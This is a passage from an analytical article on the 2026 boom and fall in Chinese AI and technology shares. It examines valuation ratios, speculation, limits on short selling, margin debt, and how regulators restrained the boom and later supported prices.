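2. Buyers counted on selling to later buyers for more.
3. Investors who thought the shares too expensive could not push prices down.
4. Prices therefore had to collapse.

#### Did prices imply improbable profits?

The STAR 50 index tracks 50 of the largest companies on the STAR Market. At its high, it traded at nearly 250 times the companies' profits over the previous twelve months, so 100 yuan bought about 0.4 yuan of yearly profit. Profits would have to grow about tenfold to bring that ratio down to a more ordinary 25 without a fall in the index.

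*China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) put the index at more than 80 times forecast profits at its June 30 peak, so analysts expected profits to roughly triple. Even if they were right, buyers were paying a very high price.

The argument that there was a bubble is weak for CXMT. The Shanghai Stock Exchange put its shares at 128 times past profit at the end of July, but its profits were rising so fast that the ratio was only 32 to 36 at the pace the company expected for the first half of 2026. The main doubt is whether those profits will last once the memory shortage ends.

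Unitree is a much better candidate for a bubble. Its IPO price was 219 times yearly profit, and the shares closed their first day at 5.6 times the IPO price:

219 × 5.6 ≈ 1,230 times yearly profit

Its profit then fell. Even so, in November JPMorgan set a target price above that first-day close, while Goldman Sachs's target was less than half that close. When two large banks disagree this much, it is hard to show that no defensible valuation supports a price, but easy to show that the price needs very optimistic assumptions.

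Fund managers were among the harshest critics. Leo Wang of Qianchuang Capital in Beijing told Reuters that a fixation on technology had caused "a severe bubble in certain sectors" and drained money from others. Wang Zhuo of Shanghai Zhuozhu Investment Management expected chipmakers and AI suppliers to fall into a price war, like other Chinese manufacturers. Ruiying Zhao, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, was more cautious, telling Chan that a lasting rise would need sustainable revenue, visible profit margins and realistic valuations.

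By October, Goldman Sachs was recommending dozens of Chinese AI shares, including CXMT and Innolight. William Bratton of BNP Paribas also said careful investors could find opportunities. Innolight had already fallen about 60 percent by then, so prices could still have been too high in June.

Officials also presented the fall as having made shares cheap. In late November Xinhua put ChiNext, an index of growth companies listed in Shenzhen, at 25 times earnings, below the Nasdaq's 28. It gave a ratio of 53 for the STAR 50, compared with Reuters's figure of about 100 a month earlier. Much of this gap probably comes from the method, because Xinhua's figure excluded companies that lose money. Suppose two companies are worth 100 yuan each, and one earns 4 yuan while the other loses 2:

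Both companies: 200 ÷ (4 − 2) = 100 times earnings

Without the loss-maker: 100 ÷ 4 = 25 times earnings

An investor in the index owns both companies, so the higher ratio better reflects what that investor is paying for. That ratio can also mislead, because a company may be losing money only while it builds a profitable business.

#### Were buyers counting on later buyers?

Some investors were certainly buying to resell. Those who won Unitree shares in the IPO lottery and sold them on the first day needed only a buyer. Professionals thought about timing too. In August, Sean Xiang, who runs the investment firm Hermitage Capital, said in DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?* (2026) that "one of my tasks is to gauge when the music will stop." He believed the bull market was in its second half but expected that companies could keep listing for another six months.

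An investor who knows the rally will end but stays in for further gains fits the bubble argument very well, but planning to resell doesn't make a price wrong. Venture funds buy shares to resell them, and some of the companies turn out to be worth more than the funds paid. Better evidence would be whether buyers say they would pay the same price if they had to keep the shares for five years.

Trading figures are a rough guide to how long investors planned to hold their shares. Goldman Sachs calculated that AI shares made up 42 percent of the value of Chinese shares on the mainland and in Hong Kong but 57 percent of the trading. Relative to their value, AI shares therefore traded almost twice as much as other shares. This suggests that many owners planned to hold them only briefly, though investors also trade more when there is more news.

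#### Could pessimists correct the price?

Short selling was difficult and rare in Hong Kong, and even rarer on the mainland. In June mainland investors bought 5.91 trillion yuan of shares with borrowed money and sold only 20.6 billion yuan of borrowed shares, a ratio of nearly 290 to 1. Very few of the people who thought AI shares were too expensive bet against them.

Prices can also fall without short sellers, because existing owners can sell and companies can issue new shares while the price is high, as Zhipu did in July. Reuters reported that state-backed investors sold during rallies to limit gains. The shortage of short sellers probably let prices rise further and delayed the correction, but technology indices eventually fell by more than 40 percent with hardly any short selling.

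#### Did prices have to collapse?

Even if every earlier step is right, share prices need not crash, because profits can catch up while prices stand still. Something like this had begun in the STAR 50 index. Its ratio of price to past profit fell by about 60 percent, from nearly 250 to about 100, while the index fell by 40 percent. The difference implies that the profits of the companies in the index grew by about half, unless changes in its membership distorted the comparison. If prices had stayed at their June level, growth in profits alone would have lowered the ratio to roughly 170.

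The argument also gives no date. Investors who had called the market a bubble in April, before the STAR 50 rose 75 percent in three months, would have missed the whole rise. They would not have missed much in the end, because a 75 percent gain followed by a 40 percent loss leaves an investor only 5 percent ahead:

1.75 × 0.60 = 1.05

Anyone who bought at the June peak lost 40 percent over the same fall.

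### The fall from July to December

The mainland market weakened in the first half of July and fell broadly on July 16, the day investors applied for CXMT's shares. The release of Kimi K3 that evening pushed down Zhipu and other technology shares. Foreign investors also withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan (about $13 billion) from mainland shares in the third quarter, more than half of what they had put in during the second.

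Hong Kong's market was clearly weak in September, and nearly half of the quarter's new listings fell below their IPO price. By October 8 Zhipu was worth about a quarter of its June peak. Mainland technology shares fell sharply at the end of September, after a US-China summit brought no breakthrough on technology and rising bond yields made expensive shares less attractive. ChiNext lost 4.53 percent on September 28 alone, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026).

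The selling then became international. The Nasdaq fell from a record in early October, and an index of American chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). In China, three technology indices had lost a combined $1.7 trillion since the end of June, according to a Bloomberg count cited in 안's *中 기술주 지수 시총, 2300조 증발"…창업판 지수 6월 대비 49% 하락* (2026).

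The table combines declines from Yicai Global's *China’s Stock Exchanges Cut Margin Requirements Again to Boost Sluggish Market* (2026) with later closing levels from 배 (2026), in *[중국증시 마감] 기술주 팔고 방어주로…촹예반 4.48% 급락, 백주∙은행株만 선방*. ChiNext's final level is calculated from the previous day's close in 金融界's *A股收评：创业板冲高回落，科创50跌超1%* (2026).

| Index | End of June to late November | September 28 | December 4 | Change between those dates |
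|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | −13.7% | 3,824 | 3,619 | −5% |
| Shenzhen Component | −36.7% | 12,859 | 10,701 | −17% |
| ChiNext | −49.1% | 3,140 | About 2,354 | −25% |
| STAR Composite | −46.5% | – | – | – |

Growth shares fell more than three times as far as the overall Shanghai market, so this was mainly a fall in technology shares. Investors still owed about 2.4 trillion yuan on margin loans in late October, and industry insiders told Yicai that widespread forced selling was not a risk. At the end of June, the average account held assets worth 296 percent of its debt, so its shares could fall about 53 percent before the account reached the 140 percent level. A borrower who started at that average, owned only ChiNext-like shares and repaid nothing would have come very close to 140 percent by late November. Similar borrowers with more debt relative to their assets would have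 fallen below it earlier.

#### Why the fall doesn't settle the question

A steep fall in a share's price can be reasonable, even if the old price was reasonable too, when investors learn that the company may lose its best customers. Innolight's customers include American data centers, and Washington was moving toward banning its products from them. Traders also blamed tax bills and high prices, and Reuters found no single event that had started the selling.

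Xinhua stressed shocks from abroad, particularly swings in American and Korean technology shares. These shocks explain part of the autumn fall but not its beginning. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland companies, closed on October 22 at 20.2 percent below its June 22 high, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). Those figures imply that the index was already down about 14 percent by September 28, before the Nasdaq reached its record. So around 70 percent of the fall came while American technology shares were still near their highs or rising.

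The early start and the greater depth make it likely that Chinese prices had been unusually high. They don't show which shares were in a bubble, or that buyers in June could have known it. Prices can also fall too far, so a low share price in December doesn't prove that the share was overpriced in June. If it did, the 11.6 percent jump in ChiNext on November 27 (Yicai Global, *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures*, 2026) would equally prove that the market had become too pessimistic.

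### Officials restrained the boom, then supported prices

Regulators tried to slow borrowing early in the year. From January 19 the exchanges required security worth 100 percent of any new margin loan, up from 80 percent, so an investor with 1 million yuan could borrow 1 million instead of 1.25 million. The balance of margin loans barely changed from February to April but rose by more than 300 billion yuan in the next two months. The rule may have limited the boom, but it did not stop it. In 2015 the exchanges did not raise the requirement to 100 percent until November, months after the crash.

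Officials also cracked down on high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within fractions of a second. Hong Kong's securities regulator warned banks in January about "serious deficiencies" in how they prepared IPOs, and said it would consider a senior banker overstretched if they were handling six or more at once. These measures by the regulator help small investors mainly by making prospectuses more reliable, but do nothing to stop them from overpaying for shares.

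By autumn, officials were trying to lift prices. On November 30 the exchanges returned the margin requirement to 80 percent, which could free nearly 400 billion yuan for new borrowing, according to People's Daily Online's *China cuts margin requirements for A shares* (2026). Three days earlier the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for a bigger role for Central Huijin, a state investment company that buys shares to steady the market. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported that investors had already put a net 800 billion yuan into stock index funds since early October. State-backed funds probably supplied a good part of that money.

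Yang Delong, chief economist at First Seafront Fund, thought the measures could help the market recover because many good shares had become attractive. The measures may also encourage the belief that companies the state favors are safer than they look, which led Chen Wensheng to buy. On December 4, a week after the State Council's announcement, investors sold technology shares again, and ChiNext fell 4.48 percent.
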